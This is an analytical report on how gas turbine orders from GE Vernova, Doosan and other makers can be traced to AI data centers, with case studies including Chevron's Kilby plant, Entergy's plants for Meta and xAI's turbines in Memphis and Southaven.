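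By December 2025, Entergy had started building the first two units, which make up the Franklin Farms Power Station. They will supply about 1,500 MW to Meta's data center and other customers in the region (Cook, 2025, *Entergy Louisiana Breaks Ground in Richland Parish for Two Gas-Fired Power Plants*). Louisiana Economic Development, a state agency, describes the plant in its notice *Entergy Louisiana Breaks Ground on New, State-of-the-Art Generation Facilities* as an investment in reliability and in the economy of north Louisiana. Both descriptions are accurate, but someone who read only the state's notice might take Franklin Farms for an ordinary utility project.

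On March 27, 2026, Entergy and Meta announced seven more gas plants totaling more than 5,200 MW. Under the agreement, Meta pays the full cost of serving its campus, according to the Shreveport-Bossier Journal's *Entergy Louisiana, Meta announce massive expansion agreement* (2026). Including the original three, Entergy now plans ten plants for Meta.

Each unit will produce about 750 MW, which suggests one gas turbine of the largest class with a steam turbine and extra burners. The turbine maker is harder to identify than the customer, whereas the opposite is true in the other three cases. Mitsubishi is a plausible supplier because Entergy's Orange County plant in Texas uses its turbines, but a utility can easily switch makers when production slots are scarce.

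The ten units would need roughly 4 GW of gas turbines by GE Vernova's way of counting. If GE Vernova supplied them and classed Entergy as a traditional customer, its data center figure would exclude all 4 GW. The excluded capacity, for a single Meta campus, would equal about a sixth of the 24 GW that GE Vernova attributes to data centers.

### Direct purchases by AI companies

GE Vernova has told investors that hyperscalers buy from it directly, but well-documented cases of a hyperscaler buying heavy-duty turbines in its own name from any of the three makers are hard to find. AI companies have bought other generating equipment. xAI has bought turbines for its own campuses, and according to EnergyCapital HTX, Anthropic ordered 470 MW of equipment from ERock, a Houston company that builds plants from small gas engines.

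The Anthropic order is unusually clear because the supplier, ERock, named the AI company. ERock did not name the customer in a July 2026 permit application for 3,428 engines south of Midland, Texas, with a total output of 1,543 MW. The engines would provide bridging power to a nearby "third party", according to Oil & Gas Watch's *West Texas ranch could host over 3,400 gas-fired engines for power project* (2026). That customer may be a data center.

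### When each fact became public

The table compares the four heavy-duty cases. The status row gives the latest that can be established as of late 2026.

| | Chevron and Engine No. 1 | Homer City Redevelopment | NRG | Entergy Louisiana |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Site | Near Pecos, Texas | Homer City, Pennsylvania | No site publicly tied to the reserved turbines | Richland Parish, Louisiana, for the first two units |
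| Turbines | Seven GE Vernova 7HAs, five of them for Kilby | Seven GE Vernova 7HA.02s | Two GE Vernova 7HAs | Probably one large turbine per unit, maker unconfirmed |
| Plant output | 2.67 GW | Up to 4.5 GW | 1.2 GW, in a 5.4 GW plan | 1.5 GW for the first two units, over 5.2 GW more planned |
| Turbine deal public | January 28, 2025 (reservations), November 2025 (orders) | April 2, 2025 | February 2025 (reservations) | No separate announcement found |
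| Permit or utility filing | October 17, 2025 | April 4, 2025 | September 2025, if Tolar is the site | October 2024 |
| User of the power public | April 1, 2026 (talks), June 22, 2026 (contract) | No confirmed tenant | No confirmed tenant | December 2024 |
| Was the turbine deal the first public sign? | Yes | Yes, by two days | Yes | No |
| Did it name the user? | No | No | No | Not applicable |
| Dedicated or grid? | Dedicated, with a grid connection planned later | Mainly for its campus, with lines to two grids | Planned for two grid regions, with data centers as target customers | Built for Meta but also serves the grid |
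| Status | Contract signed, no reported investment decision | Permit review finished in November 2025 | In development | First two units under construction |

Turbine news was most useful at Kilby, where it came almost nine months before the permit application. But the announcement mentioned the Southeast, Midwest and West, so someone who took those regions literally might not have looked for the site in Texas.

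NRG's reservation gave a similar lead of about seven months, if the two turbines are meant for the Tolar plant. But more than a year and a half after the announcement, an outsider still could not say with confidence where they would go. At Homer City, the developer announced the turbine deal at the same time as the rest of the project.

In Louisiana, the utility's regulator was the best source. Entergy had to explain why it needed three new units, and it cited a single large customer. A utility with steady growth across many towns would have given a much vaguer reason. Purchases can also be traced this way only where the law requires power companies to justify new plants in public, and most independent power producers in Texas face no such requirement.

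### The buyer of a turbine and the user of its power

At Kilby, Engine No. 1 reserved the turbines, Chevron's subsidiary Energy Forge One owns the planned plant, and Microsoft will buy the electricity. Microsoft also rents computing power to AI developers, so another company might train or run its models there. Even a complete and correct record of the turbine sale could list only Engine No. 1.

Smaller machines can have just as many companies between the manufacturer and the data center. ERock has started building a $473 million, 366 MW plant for the utility El Paso Electric, which will supply Meta's data center campus in El Paso, according to EnergyCapital HTX. ERock assembles the generators and Meta uses the power, with the utility between them, so Meta's name might not appear in an engine maker's sales records.

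Some contracts tie a plant to its user more firmly than others. Microsoft's 20-year agreement covers most of the period in which a buyer would normally expect to run a new turbine heavily. NRG's letters of intent commit the company to much less. Entergy's plants will probably outlast any one contract with Meta, and the grid can use their output if the data center needs less than planned. An announcement that names a power user is therefore good evidence of who wanted the plant built, but somewhat weaker evidence of who will use its electricity in the 2040s.

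Competitive Power Ventures (CPV) is building another plant near Kilby, a 1,350 MW combined-cycle project in Ward County, which borders Reeves County. The plant has a state loan and will supply the Texas grid from 2029, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Announces Texas Energy Fund Loan* (2025). It could easily be mistaken for a data center project because it will also use GE Vernova turbines and is in West Texas, which the article in Insurance Journal (2025) describes as an emerging hub for AI data centers.

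Judging by the output, CPV's order would probably be for two of the largest turbines with steam equipment. In a list of sales by state, buyer type and model, it would look much like a purchase for a private campus. Some of the plant's electricity may well reach data centers through the grid, but the order would be no better evidence of any particular data center than Oglethorpe's orders are in Georgia.

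### What the makers' slot lists would add

GE Vernova's private list of reserved slots would have revealed the Chevron project earlier than any public source. If Engine No. 1, an investment firm with no utility customers, made its first reservations in 2023, a reader of the list could have seen them up to a year and a half before the announcement. The firm had reserved several of the largest turbines on the market for delivery from late 2026. Allowing about two years for installation and commissioning, the reader could have inferred that a very large plant would open around late 2028.

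This would have forecast the amount of power well and the date reasonably well. It would not have revealed Microsoft as the customer, because Engine No. 1 had no customer when it made the reservations. Nor would it have revealed Pecos as the site, unless the firm had already picked it in private. Someone with the list would have had to keep watching Engine No. 1 for about two more years to learn the customer and the site.

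The list would probably have helped with Homer City too. GE Vernova was due to deliver the first turbines in 2026, not much more than a year after the April 2025 announcement, and new customers already had to wait longer than that. The developer therefore probably reserved its slots well before the announcement. The list would also show whether GE Vernova still holds all seven slots for Homer City, which would help because the project's progress is hard to follow from outside.

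In NRG's case, the contract files would mainly help match turbines to sites. They should show how many of the nine turbines NRG has reserved, when it must sign firm orders and whether it has chosen Tolar. NRG might not know who will ultimately use the power, and in that case GE Vernova would not know either.

Entergy's entries in the slot list would be the hardest to interpret. Its utilities have been building similar gas plants in Louisiana, Texas and Mississippi, so the list might show a dozen large turbines under one corporate name. Xcel Energy, a utility group in the western and midwestern United States, would present the same problem. Power Magazine reports that Xcel has an alliance with GE Vernova covering gas turbines and wind equipment. For both groups, filings with state regulators would be more informative than the list.

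The list would also contain purchases like CPV's. An investigator who had no other information and treated every large order in West Texas as a sign of an AI data center would have counted both CPV's and Chevron's, and would have been wrong about CPV's.

### Why the traced cases are not a random sample

These four cases cover only a small part of the market. Homer City's seven turbines, Chevron's seven and NRG's two total 16, or about 6 GW by GE Vernova's method. If the company counts all three buyers as data center customers, these turbines make up about a quarter of the 24 GW in that category. GE Vernova took orders for more than three times as many heavy-duty turbines, 52, in the second quarter of 2026 alone.

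The makers' announcements give little help in tracing the remaining orders. When GE Vernova signed 20 GW of new contracts in that quarter, Strazik named the United States, Brazil and Qatar as examples of where the customers were, according to Jaffe. Mitsubishi's finance chief told investors in August 2026 that the company had booked ten large turbines in three months, four from the United States and six for Japan. Any of the four U.S. orders could be for Entergy's Meta plants, a different data center or an ordinary utility project.

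All three cases with a confirmed maker involve GE Vernova, so they provide little evidence of how easily someone could trace a purchase from Siemens Energy or Mitsubishi. A possible Siemens Energy case is Project Matador, a planned data center campus near Amarillo, Texas. State regulators gave final approval for 90 Siemens turbines there in February 2026, according to Hester (2026), and a month later the developer applied to add another 5 GW. A permit allows the developer to install the turbines but doesn't prove that it has reserved or paid for them, so Matador would need a documented purchase before it could be added to the table.

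Disclosure rules also affect the sample. Texas puts permit notices, tax applications and much of its grid queue online, which makes a plant like Kilby easy to trace. A similar plant in a country with closed permit files would leave far fewer public records. Two of the buyers also had reasons to seek publicity, since Homer City's developer needed tenants and NRG wanted investors to know it had secured turbines.

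Kilby is the best-documented case, but it looks easier to trace in hindsight than it was. After Microsoft signed its contract, writers had good reason to go back through the plant's filings. The following month, for example, Krimmel (2026) used them in *Chevron is building a truly massive natural gas plant for Microsoft* to work out how many turbines Chevron planned and who made them. If Microsoft had pulled out in May, fewer people would have looked, and Kilby might now seem like another speculative plant.

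The four cases therefore cannot show what share of turbine purchases outsiders could trace to an AI company. A fair test would follow every reservation the makers accepted in a year such as 2024 to see whether it led to a data center, a grid plant or nothing, but only the makers have a list of those reservations.

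## Whether AI builders need the three makers' turbines

Colossus 2, the largest AI data center operating in September 2026, gets much of its power from turbines that would not appear in the large-turbine sales of GE Vernova, Siemens Energy or Mitsubishi Power. Its owner, xAI (now SpaceXAI), installed dozens of small turbines and bought its first large ones from Doosan Enerbility in South Korea. If other AI companies can do the same, anyone tracking only the three makers' large turbines will miss many clusters.

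### xAI's turbines in Memphis

xAI opened the first Colossus data center in 2024, in a former appliance factory in Memphis, Tennessee. The local grid could not supply enough power at first, so the company brought in gas turbines on trailers. The county health department regarded them as temporary and did not initially require air permits. In January 2025, xAI applied for a permit for 15 turbines. Two months later the Southern Environmental Law Center, a legal nonprofit, had the site photographed from the air and counted 35. Thermal images from April showed that 33 of them were hot.

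The county granted the permit in July 2025 for 15 turbines totaling 247 MW, or about 16.5 MW each. That size matches the Titan 130 from Solar Turbines, one of the small models planned for Kilby.

Solaris Energy Infrastructure, a Houston company that rents out turbines, supplied much of xAI's equipment. In 2025 it told investors that it had formed a joint venture with an xAI affiliate to provide about 900 MW. Solaris buys most of its turbines from Solar Turbines, so even a complete list of that maker's sales might show only Solaris as the customer for those turbines. Rental companies can also move a turbine from one customer to another, which the original sales record would not show.

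### The permit dispute in Southaven

For Colossus 2, xAI put its generators just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. According to Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Launches Clean Air Lawsuit Over xAI ‘Colossus’ Data Center*, installation began on August 1, 2025, and the state's environmental regulator exempted the turbines because they were "mobile" and would stay for less than a year. The NAACP (2026), the civil rights group that brought the suit, says in its complaint that xAI and its subsidiary MZX Tech had installed 27 turbines by December.

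Reporters and campaigners then had to keep revising the count. *Drone Footage Shows Musk's AI Power Plant Flouting Clean Air Regulations* (Simon, 2026), published in February, included drone and thermal images of turbines running without permits. In July, Reuters obtained emails between regulators and xAI's representatives that put the number of unpermitted turbines for Colossus 2 at 59, most of them in Southaven. xAI had acknowledged 27 in January, according to *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted* (Stanciuc, 2026). By the end of July, the figure for Southaven alone was 69.

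If all 69 were 16.5 MW machines, they could produce about 1.1 GW, close to the 1.2 GW that a campus the size of Colossus 2 probably needs. The actual mix of models may differ, but this estimate suggests that a company can power one of the world's largest clusters without heavy-duty turbines, if it accepts the fuel costs and legal trouble.

The filings in the lawsuit connect a power plant to a particular AI model more clearly than most turbine contracts do. In June 2026 the Justice Department intervened on xAI's side, and the Defense Department said that the data center powered by the gas plant was critical to national security (DiGangi, *DOJ intervenes on behalf of xAI in data center gas turbine lawsuit*, 2026). xAI argued that the NAACP could not sue on its members' behalf and that states have the main responsibility for air quality standards (Route Fifty, *Department of Justice sides with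 Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit*, 2026).

Much of the legal argument was about whether the turbines were mobile. The plaintiffs said that each one weighs 200,000 pounds and is more than 100 feet long, according to Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Asks Judge to Order Elon Musk’s xAI to Shut Down Gas* (2026). On October 30, Judge Debra Brown denied xAI's request to dismiss the case. *SpaceXAI could face $6.1M in Southaven water permit fines* (Rozier, 2026) reports that she found the state had misread the federal exemption for mobile generators and that the turbines clearly did not fit it. The regulator replied that it was not a party to the case or bound by the order, and that xAI could still appeal.

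The $6.1 million penalty reported in the same article concerns stormwater permits, not the turbines' air permits. Mississippi regulators say xAI started construction at two Southaven properties without the permits that control polluted stormwater. The maximum fine is $25,000 a day, so $6.1 million would cover 244 days of violations, or 122 days at each site. The state has not confirmed the amount. xAI disclosed it in a securities filing on October 22, which it would not have had to do before its parent, SpaceX, went public in June.

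xAI agreed in July to remove all 69 temporary turbines. The headline of Nguyen (2026), in *SpaceXAI to remove 69 temporary turbines at Southaven facility by 2027*, gives the deadline as 2027, while Campbell (2026), in *SpaceXAI says it will take a year to fully remove unpermitted gas*, reports that full removal would take a year, which points to mid-2027. In the meantime, xAI has a permit for 41 permanent turbines at the site. An anonymously compiled timeline, *Wiki/Primary documents*, dates the state board's approval to March 10, 2026. xAI had applied for about 1.2 GW, or an average of 29 MW per turbine, so even its permanent plant in Southaven will consist of small machines.

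### Doosan's orders in the United States

xAI has also ordered heavy-duty turbines, but from a maker outside the three. Doosan announced in October 2025 that a large American technology company had ordered two 380 MW turbines, and in December that the same customer had ordered three more. In January 2026, Elon Musk replied "True" to a social media post that named xAI as the buyer, according to The Korea Times' *Doosan chair heads to US as Elon Musk confirms xAI's gas turbine*. The public therefore learned the buyer's name about three months after the first contract, compared with 14 months for Microsoft's link to Kilby. South Korea's stock exchange requires listed companies to announce supply contracts that are large relative to their sales, so a Doosan order is easier to notice than one at GE Vernova.

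The post said the five turbines would power a cluster equivalent to more than 600,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips. Five turbines produce 1.9 GW in simple cycle, which would be enough for about 630,000 chips at 2 kilowatts each, with one turbine in three kept as a spare.

Doosan's large-turbine orders for American data centers are:

| Contract | Turbines | Buyer | Delivery |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2025 | 2 | xAI | By the end of 2026 |
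| December 2025 | 3 | xAI | One in 2027, two in 2028 |
| March 2026 | 7 | Not disclosed | One a month from May 2029 |

The delivery dates for the second contract come from Asia Business Daily's *Doosan Enerbility Secures Additional Order for Three Gas Turbines*, and those for the third from Turbomachinery Magazine. In less than half a year, the wait grew from about 14 months to more than three years. In March 2026, GE Vernova could not deliver a new heavy-duty turbine before 2029 either, so by then Doosan had mostly lost its speed advantage. xAI got its early turbines partly because it ordered before the rush reached Doosan. Doosan finished a turbine for xAI and held a shipping ceremony by early October 2026, according to 김 (2026) in *두산에너빌리티, 美 가스터빈 공급 '첫발'···엔시날 수주 이어질까*.

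The buyer of the other seven is uncertain. Enerdata's *Doosan Energy will supply 2.7 GW of gas turbines* calls it an undisclosed US company, but Asia Business Daily's *[Market Focus] Doosan Enerbility Rises 3% on First U.S. Steam Turbine Order* attributes all 12 to xAI's data centers. Doosan's steam turbine orders weakly suggest a single buyer. The company took orders for six 370 MW steam turbines from the United States in March and May. A plant with two 380 MW gas turbines would normally need one steam turbine of about that size, so six would fit 12 gas turbines exactly, but would fit separate purchases of five and seven less well. However, a second buyer could easily have chosen a different layout, so I would not treat the match as identifying the buyer.

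Whether Doosan has passed Siemens Energy depends on which turbines are counted. 헤럴드경제 미주판's *‘가스터빈 다크호스’ 두산에너빌, 美 시장서 전통 강호 獨에 압승 [비즈360]* (2026) gives McCoy's figures for US orders of turbines of at least 215 MW in the first half of 2026. 김 gives a narrower count of this year's orders for H-class turbines, the most advanced type.

| Maker | 215 MW and above | H-class |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GE Vernova | 13 | 6 |
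| Mitsubishi | 8 | 4 |
| Doosan | 7 | 7 |
| Siemens Energy | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 29 | 18 |

Doosan is far ahead of Siemens Energy in both totals, with 24% of the first and 39% of the second, but it may not have sold more gigawatts to the United States. Turbomachinery Magazine's *Siemens Energy Posts Record Backlog, Joining GE Vernova and Baker Hughes* (2026) reports that Siemens Energy attributed its record gas orders from April to June largely to US demand, including large data center orders. Siemens Energy probably sold American customers many turbines below 215 MW, since its average order in an earlier quarter was for only about 120 MW.

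All seven of Doosan's turbines in these counts were for a data center, and tracking only the three makers' orders would have missed them. If a third of the other makers' 22 large turbines were also for data centers, Doosan supplied about half of the large turbines that American data centers ordered directly in those six months. If 60% were, Doosan still supplied about a third.

Doosan would also be fairly easy to monitor, because it is a single listed company with one turbine factory, in Changwon, and its turbines have to pass through US customs. It can make about eight turbines a year and plans to make 12 a year by 2028. Those 12 would total 4.6 GW, less than a fifth of GE Vernova's planned output for that year. *가스터빈 주문 밀려드는데…두산, 연 12기로 충분할까* (김, 2026) reports 24 orders over the company's history, half of them from the first half of 2026.

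Doosan's success also weakens the advantage that the three makers get from their turbines' longer operating records. Doosan entered its home market only in 2019, so its turbines have a shorter record than GE Vernova's. A lender might object to that, but a buyer with enough of its own money can accept the risk in exchange for earlier delivery.

### Ansaldo and second-hand turbines

The shortage has attracted other makers. Ansaldo Energia has returned to the American market (Patel, 2026, *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market*). One of its heavy-duty models, the AE64.3A, produces about 80 MW, so a gigawatt plant would need a dozen or more. That is still few enough for a single order to stand out in a maker's order book.

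Second-hand machines are harder to track because the maker recorded the sale years ago under a different owner. Some were not originally power plant turbines. ProEnergy, a Missouri company, builds 48 MW generators around engine cores from retired passenger jets. IEEE Spectrum reported in October 2025 that the company had sold 21 of them for two data center projects, about 1 GW in total. xAI has installed eight similar machines in Mississippi, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI installs eight converted jet engines*. If they are about as powerful as ProEnergy's, they could produce close to 400 MW. Suitable old engines are in limited supply, so second-hand machines probably matter more to individual projects than to the industry as a whole.

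SpaceX is moving to produce key gas turbine parts for its data center power, according to 이데일리's *스페이스X까지 가스터빈 부품 진출…전력난에 두산에너빌리티 주목[종목e슈]* (2026). This could ease a shortage of parts, but a company that makes parts is still far from being able to make a complete large turbine.

### Aeroderivatives as bridging power

An aeroderivative turbine arrives nearly complete, often on a trailer or steel frame, and needs much lighter foundations than a heavy-duty turbine. A developer can therefore add units as each building fills with chips, then keep them as backup once the heavy-duty turbines start up.

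GE Vernova announced in 2025 that Crusoe, which develops data centers including OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, had ordered 29 aeroderivative turbines with a total output of almost 1 GW. The announcement is better evidence than many heavy-duty reservations because it named the buyer and its purpose. Anyone tracking only large turbines would have missed this order, even though the seller was one of the three makers.

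Unit counts overstate how much capacity aeroderivatives add. GE Vernova's 61 aeroderivatives made up 54% of the units ordered in the second quarter of 2026 but only 15% to 30% of the gigawatts. The 52 heavy-duty units must account for the other 8 to 10 GW, an average of 160 to 200 MW each. That is less than half the 430 MW output of a 7HA.03, so many of the heavy-duty units must also have been smaller models. Multiplying all 113 units by 430 MW would give 49 GW, about four times the true figure.

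GE Vernova delivered 29 gas turbines in that quarter, 16 of them aeroderivatives, totaling about 3 GW. At that rate, the 61 new aeroderivative orders alone would take almost a year to ship, so customers who choose small turbines for speed are starting to create a queue for those too. Baker Hughes, the other large seller of aeroderivatives, reported that its gas technology equipment orders had grown more than fivefold, though part of that growth came from liquefied natural gas plants.

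An aeroderivative order also gives less warning, because a company may place it only a year or two before it needs the power, when permits and construction are often already visible. But the machine is likely to start shortly after delivery, so the order is better evidence of a cluster that will run soon.

### Engines and fuel cells

Piston engines and fuel cells can supply campuses on the same scale as large turbines. The 3,428 engines that ERock wants to install south of Midland would produce as much as three or four 7HA.03s in simple cycle. VoltaGrid announced in October 2025 that it would provide 2.3 GW for Oracle's AI data centers, mostly from gas engines. Bloom Energy's fuel cells, which make electricity from gas without burning it, have also attracted data center customers, some through an agreement for up to 1 GW with the utility American Electric Power. Each technology's share of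 on-site data center power is hard to calculate, partly because many developers have not chosen their equipment. In Nam (2026), *Doosan on track for growth as portfolio aligns with AI industry*, an analyst at Kiwoom Securities estimates that more than 70% of the 1,000 GW of gas plants under development worldwide have no announced turbine supplier. Engines also come from many more factories than large turbines do, so anyone tracking engine orders would have to separate AI companies from thousands of other buyers.

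### The case for large turbines at permanent plants

Fuel savings are the strongest reason to expect AI builders to return to large turbines. A small turbine in simple cycle might turn 38% of its fuel's energy into electricity, compared with about 64% for a large combined-cycle plant. For a campus that uses 1 GW all year, with gas at $4 per million British thermal units, the larger plant would save roughly $130 million a year in fuel. Over 20 years, the savings would be about $2.6 billion, enough to pay for a good part of the plant.

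But the annual fuel saving is less than 1% of the cost of the chips. A 1 GW campus could hold about 500,000 chips at 2 kilowatts each, which would cost $15 billion at $30,000 per chip. A company would lose far more by leaving them idle for a year than by burning extra gas. This explains why xAI did not wait, and it also means a company already running on small turbines may be in no hurry to replace them.

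Developers that plan several years ahead seem to prefer large plants. Project Star, in Encinal, Texas, is a planned $22.3 billion, 6.5 GW combined-cycle plant that would supply a 5 GW AI campus next door and sell its surplus to the grid. Its developers aim to start the first phase in 2029 and finish in 2032, according to *텍사스 AI 전력시장 열린다* (홍, 2026). They have not chosen a turbine supplier. The US and South Korean governments back the project and want Korean firms to take part, so Doosan could win some of the work. But the plant would need about ten of the largest turbines, and supplying them all would take most of Doosan's planned output for 2028.

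Even xAI's purchases partly support this view. The company started with small turbines and then ordered five large ones, which is consistent with Strazik's account of bridging power. Its choice of Doosan for the large turbines shows only that these later orders may appear in a fourth company's backlog.

### How much a watch on the three makers would miss

A rough count of the traced projects suggests that about half of their capacity would not use the three makers' turbines. The table includes only purchases and permits with a known purpose and machine type.

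| Project | Machines | Total (GW) | From the three makers' large turbines (GW) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Homer City | Seven 7HA.02s | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Chevron's Kilby plant | Five 7HAs and 41 small turbines | 2.9 | 2.1 |
| Doosan's undisclosed buyer | Seven 380 MW turbines | 2.7 | 0 |
| xAI's Doosan order | Five 380 MW turbines | 1.9 | 0 |
| xAI's permanent Southaven plant | 41 small turbines | 1.2 | 0 |
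| Anthropic's ERock order | Small gas engines | 0.5 | 0 |
| Total | | 13.7 | 6.6 |

This probably overstates the problem for orders already placed. A lawsuit and Korean disclosure rules made xAI's and Doosan's turbines easy to find, while most of GE Vernova's 24 GW for data centers remains untraced. If two-thirds of that 24 GW is for large turbines, the three makers have at least 16 GW of large-turbine contracts for data centers. The missed share then falls to about 30%, which is the table's 7.1 GW of missed capacity out of a combined 23 GW. Counting data center contracts at Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi would lower the share further, while counting the engines, fuel cells and rented turbines missing from the table would raise it.

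The share is much higher for clusters that are running now. None of the traced plants with the three makers' heavy-duty turbines had started supplying a data center by late 2026, but xAI had been running small turbines for more than two years. Rental companies, aeroderivative sales and air permits were better guides to the self-powered clusters of 2026 than large-turbine orders. Those orders should become more useful for campuses that open from about 2028, if the planned plants are built.

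## How often a reserved turbine becomes a working plant, and when

None of the three makers appears to publish how many reserved turbines end up in working plants, how many deposits customers have forfeited, or how often customers transfer their slots. Judging by its totals, GE Vernova has had few cancellations so far, but prices were rising during that period, so few buyers would have wanted to give up a slot. A heavy-duty turbine reserved in 2026 would probably start regular operation in 2032 or 2033, at least four years after a data center begun at the same time could open.

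### What can hold up a project

Something other than the turbine often determines when a power plant can be finished. In January 2026, GE Vernova had about 10 GW of production slots left for 2029. By April, it had about 10 GW left for 2029 and 2030 combined, mostly because customers had chosen 2030 while 2029 slots were still available. Scott Strazik, GE Vernova's chief executive, said on the company's April call that these customers needed the later date because of construction schedules and other constraints, and that in many cases the turbines were "really not the gating item".

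The limited availability of construction contractors is probably the most common constraint, since the same few firms build most large gas plants and each project occupies their crews for years. A missing pipeline can be harder to fix because the developer usually depends on another company to build it. A regulator can delay a permit or approve a smaller plant. A developer that has the turbines, the site and the permit may still fail to get a loan if it has no tenant.

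A developer might have a 90% chance of securing each of these four things. If the chances were independent, it would have only a 66% chance of securing them all. The real figure would be higher, because a tenant with a strong credit rating makes it easier to get a loan and a contractor.

Customers can also decide against gas. On the April call, an analyst asked about reports that a customer in Vietnam might switch a project to renewable power. Strazik replied that the three Vietnamese projects under contract, all still reservations, were moving ahead and that customers there were discussing others.

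Many of these problems will delay a plant without cancelling it. If one customer isn't ready, the maker can offer the slot to another and give the first customer a later one. The factory then produces as many turbines as planned, but they go to different plants. Forecasts of total turbine output are therefore more reliable than forecasts for any one project.

### How fast reservations become firm orders

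Siemens Energy gives the shortest conversion time. Tobias Hang, its head of investor relations, said in June 2026 that the company was focused on turning reservations into firm orders within 6 to 12 months on average, according to S&P Global's *Siemens Energy lifts global gas turbine outlook on data center demand* (2026). This is more a goal than a measured record, but the company's other figures are consistent with it. Customers converted 12 GW of reservations in the last quarter of 2025. If Siemens Energy held about 27 GW of reservations then, as it did by June, converting them all at that pace would have taken about seven months.

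GE Vernova's conversions have been slower. Its published balances alone are not enough to calculate the conversion rate, but the newsletter article *The Gas Turbine Boom Is Real, But the Bottleneck Is the Market* (2026) gives the missing figures for the first quarter of 2026, in gigawatts.

| | Reservations | Firm orders |
| --- | --- | --- |
| End of December 2025 | 43 | 40 |
| New contracts | +19 | +2 |
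| Converted from reservation to order | −6 | +6 |
| Shipped | – | −4 |
| End of March 2026 | 56 | 44 |

Customers converted 6 GW of the 43 GW of reservations they held at the start of the quarter, or 14%. At that pace, converting all 43 GW would take almost two years, longer than the 6 to 18 months Strazik gave in March. But many of those reservations were only a few months old, and GE Vernova was selling slots further ahead, so customers had less reason to hurry.

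The second half of 2026 will be a better test. GE Vernova expects firm orders to overtake reservations by December. With at least 130 GW under contract by then, it would need more than 65 GW of firm orders. It had 53 GW in June and plans to ship about 10 GW in the second half, so customers would have to place more than 22 GW of firm orders in that period, compared with about 20 GW in the first half. On GE Vernova's July call, Strazik said customers were turning reservations into projects "largely" on schedule.

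Even if many reservations become orders in the second half, that would not show what happens to a typical one, because customers may convert the easiest projects first and leave the weakest reservations on the company's books for years. The most useful figures would be how many reservations from a single group, such as all those signed in 2024, had become orders, moved to a later slot or lapsed.

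### Cancellations, deposits and resale

GE Vernova's gas turbine total was 83 GW at the start of 2026. Three quarters later, it was only 1 GW lower than the company's new contracts and shipments imply. Allowing for rounding, cancellations over that period were at most about 5 GW, or 6% of the starting total. They could be higher if the company subtracts cancellations before it reports new contracts.

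A low cancellation rate in 2026 is weak evidence about later years, because rising prices make a reserved slot more valuable. Suppose a buyer agreed to pay $100 million for a turbine and put down $25 million. If a new turbine now costs $150 million, a buyer who canceled would lose the deposit and the right to buy at $50 million below the current price. A buyer whose project had failed would do better to sell the slot than to cancel, if the contract allowed it.

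The incentive reverses when prices fall. The same buyer still owes $75 million, so if a new turbine costs only $70 million, it is cheaper to forfeit the deposit and buy again. A 25% deposit therefore discourages this kind of cancellation only until prices fall by a quarter, and the 10% to 20% payments that Siemens Energy has described would give less protection. Wood Mackenzie's *Gas turbine prices soar 195% as market faces supply-demand crisis* forecasts a price of $600 per kilowatt by the end of 2027, almost three times the 2019 level, so a return to 2019 prices would be a fall of about two-thirds. A buyer that no longer needed the power might cancel after a much smaller fall, since it would not be buying a replacement.

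Some reservations do not fix a price, so buyers who cancel them do not lose a favorable price. Firm orders are harder to cancel because cancellation charges usually rise as the manufacturer buys parts and starts work.

Little is known about resale. Reservation terms are usually confidential, but some become public. For example, a Canadian utility regulator has posted a redacted version of Maritime Electric's *Slot Reservation Agreement* for two ProEnergy turbines. Under the framework agreements that GE Vernova has proposed to hyperscalers, a turbine could pass to another company's project without a cancellation.

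Some buyers resell finished turbines. Turbomachinery Magazine (2026) reports that Hallador, an American power producer, avoided the queue by buying an existing Siemens turbine that had never been fired. This is evidence that a completed sale does not always lead to a working plant, at least not for the first buyer. Hallador's purchase would be missing from the makers' current order books.

### From a reservation in 2026 to power in the 2030s

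Strazik's statements are enough to work out a timeline for a heavy-duty turbine reserved in July 2026. The early case assumes a slot in mid-2030, and the late case assumes one at the end of 2031.

| Step | Early case | Late case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Slot reservation | July 2026 | July 2026 |
| Firm order, 6 to 18 months later | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Shipment | July 2030 | December 2031 |
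| Regular operation, 18 months after shipment | January 2032 | June 2033 |

The dates match what Strazik said in July, that turbines shipped in 2030 and 2031 would be commissioned in 2032 and 2033. His earlier rule of thumb, two years from shipment to operation, would add six months. Either way, the buyer waits between five and a half and seven and a half years. The firm order comes within the first year and a half of that wait.

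An aeroderivative turbine can start about six months after delivery. Strazik gave the example of a customer that receives aeroderivatives 24 months before its heavy-duty turbines. The heavy-duty turbines take a year longer to commission, so they would start supplying power three years after the aeroderivatives.

Building a data center takes much less time than the timeline for a large turbine. Crusoe began building OpenAI's campus in Abilene in June 2024 and had the first buildings running by September 2025, about 15 months later. xAI got its first Colossus cluster running in only 122 days because it started with an empty factory. A very large campus takes longer to finish, but its owner can fill the first buildings with chips while workers build the rest.

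If a company started an Abilene-style campus in July 2026 and reserved heavy-duty turbines the same day, its first buildings would be ready in late 2027. The turbines would start up four to six years later. Companies usually depreciate AI servers over five or six years, so the first chips might be close to retirement by then. Rather than leave them idle for that long, nearly all companies would start on aeroderivatives, engines or grid power, or choose a site where someone had already secured turbines, as Engine No. 1 had for Kilby. Many clusters will therefore start running on power that does not appear in the order books for large turbines.

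The long gap also gives buyers time to change their plans. A new transmission line usually takes four to eight years, so one that a utility started planning in 2026 could be ready between 2030 and 2034, around the same time as the turbine. If the line came first and grid power was cheap enough, the buyer might sell its turbine slot. The buyer might also keep its temporary equipment longer if that equipment was running well.

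### The US turbine boom of 1998 to 2002

American buyers also rushed to order gas turbines in the late 1990s, when many US states opened their electricity markets to competition. Independent companies planned gas plants that would sell power at market prices, and some ordered turbines in bulk before they had sites for them. In 2002, developers completed about 57 GW of gas-fired capacity in the United States, still the record for one year.

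General Electric, GE Vernova's former parent, shipped 323 heavy-duty turbines in 2002, according to its annual results (GE, 2003). The boom ended suddenly that year, with shipments falling by about half between the second quarter and the fourth. The company shipped 85 turbines in the first quarter (GE), 76 in the third and 53 in the fourth, which leaves 109 for the second.

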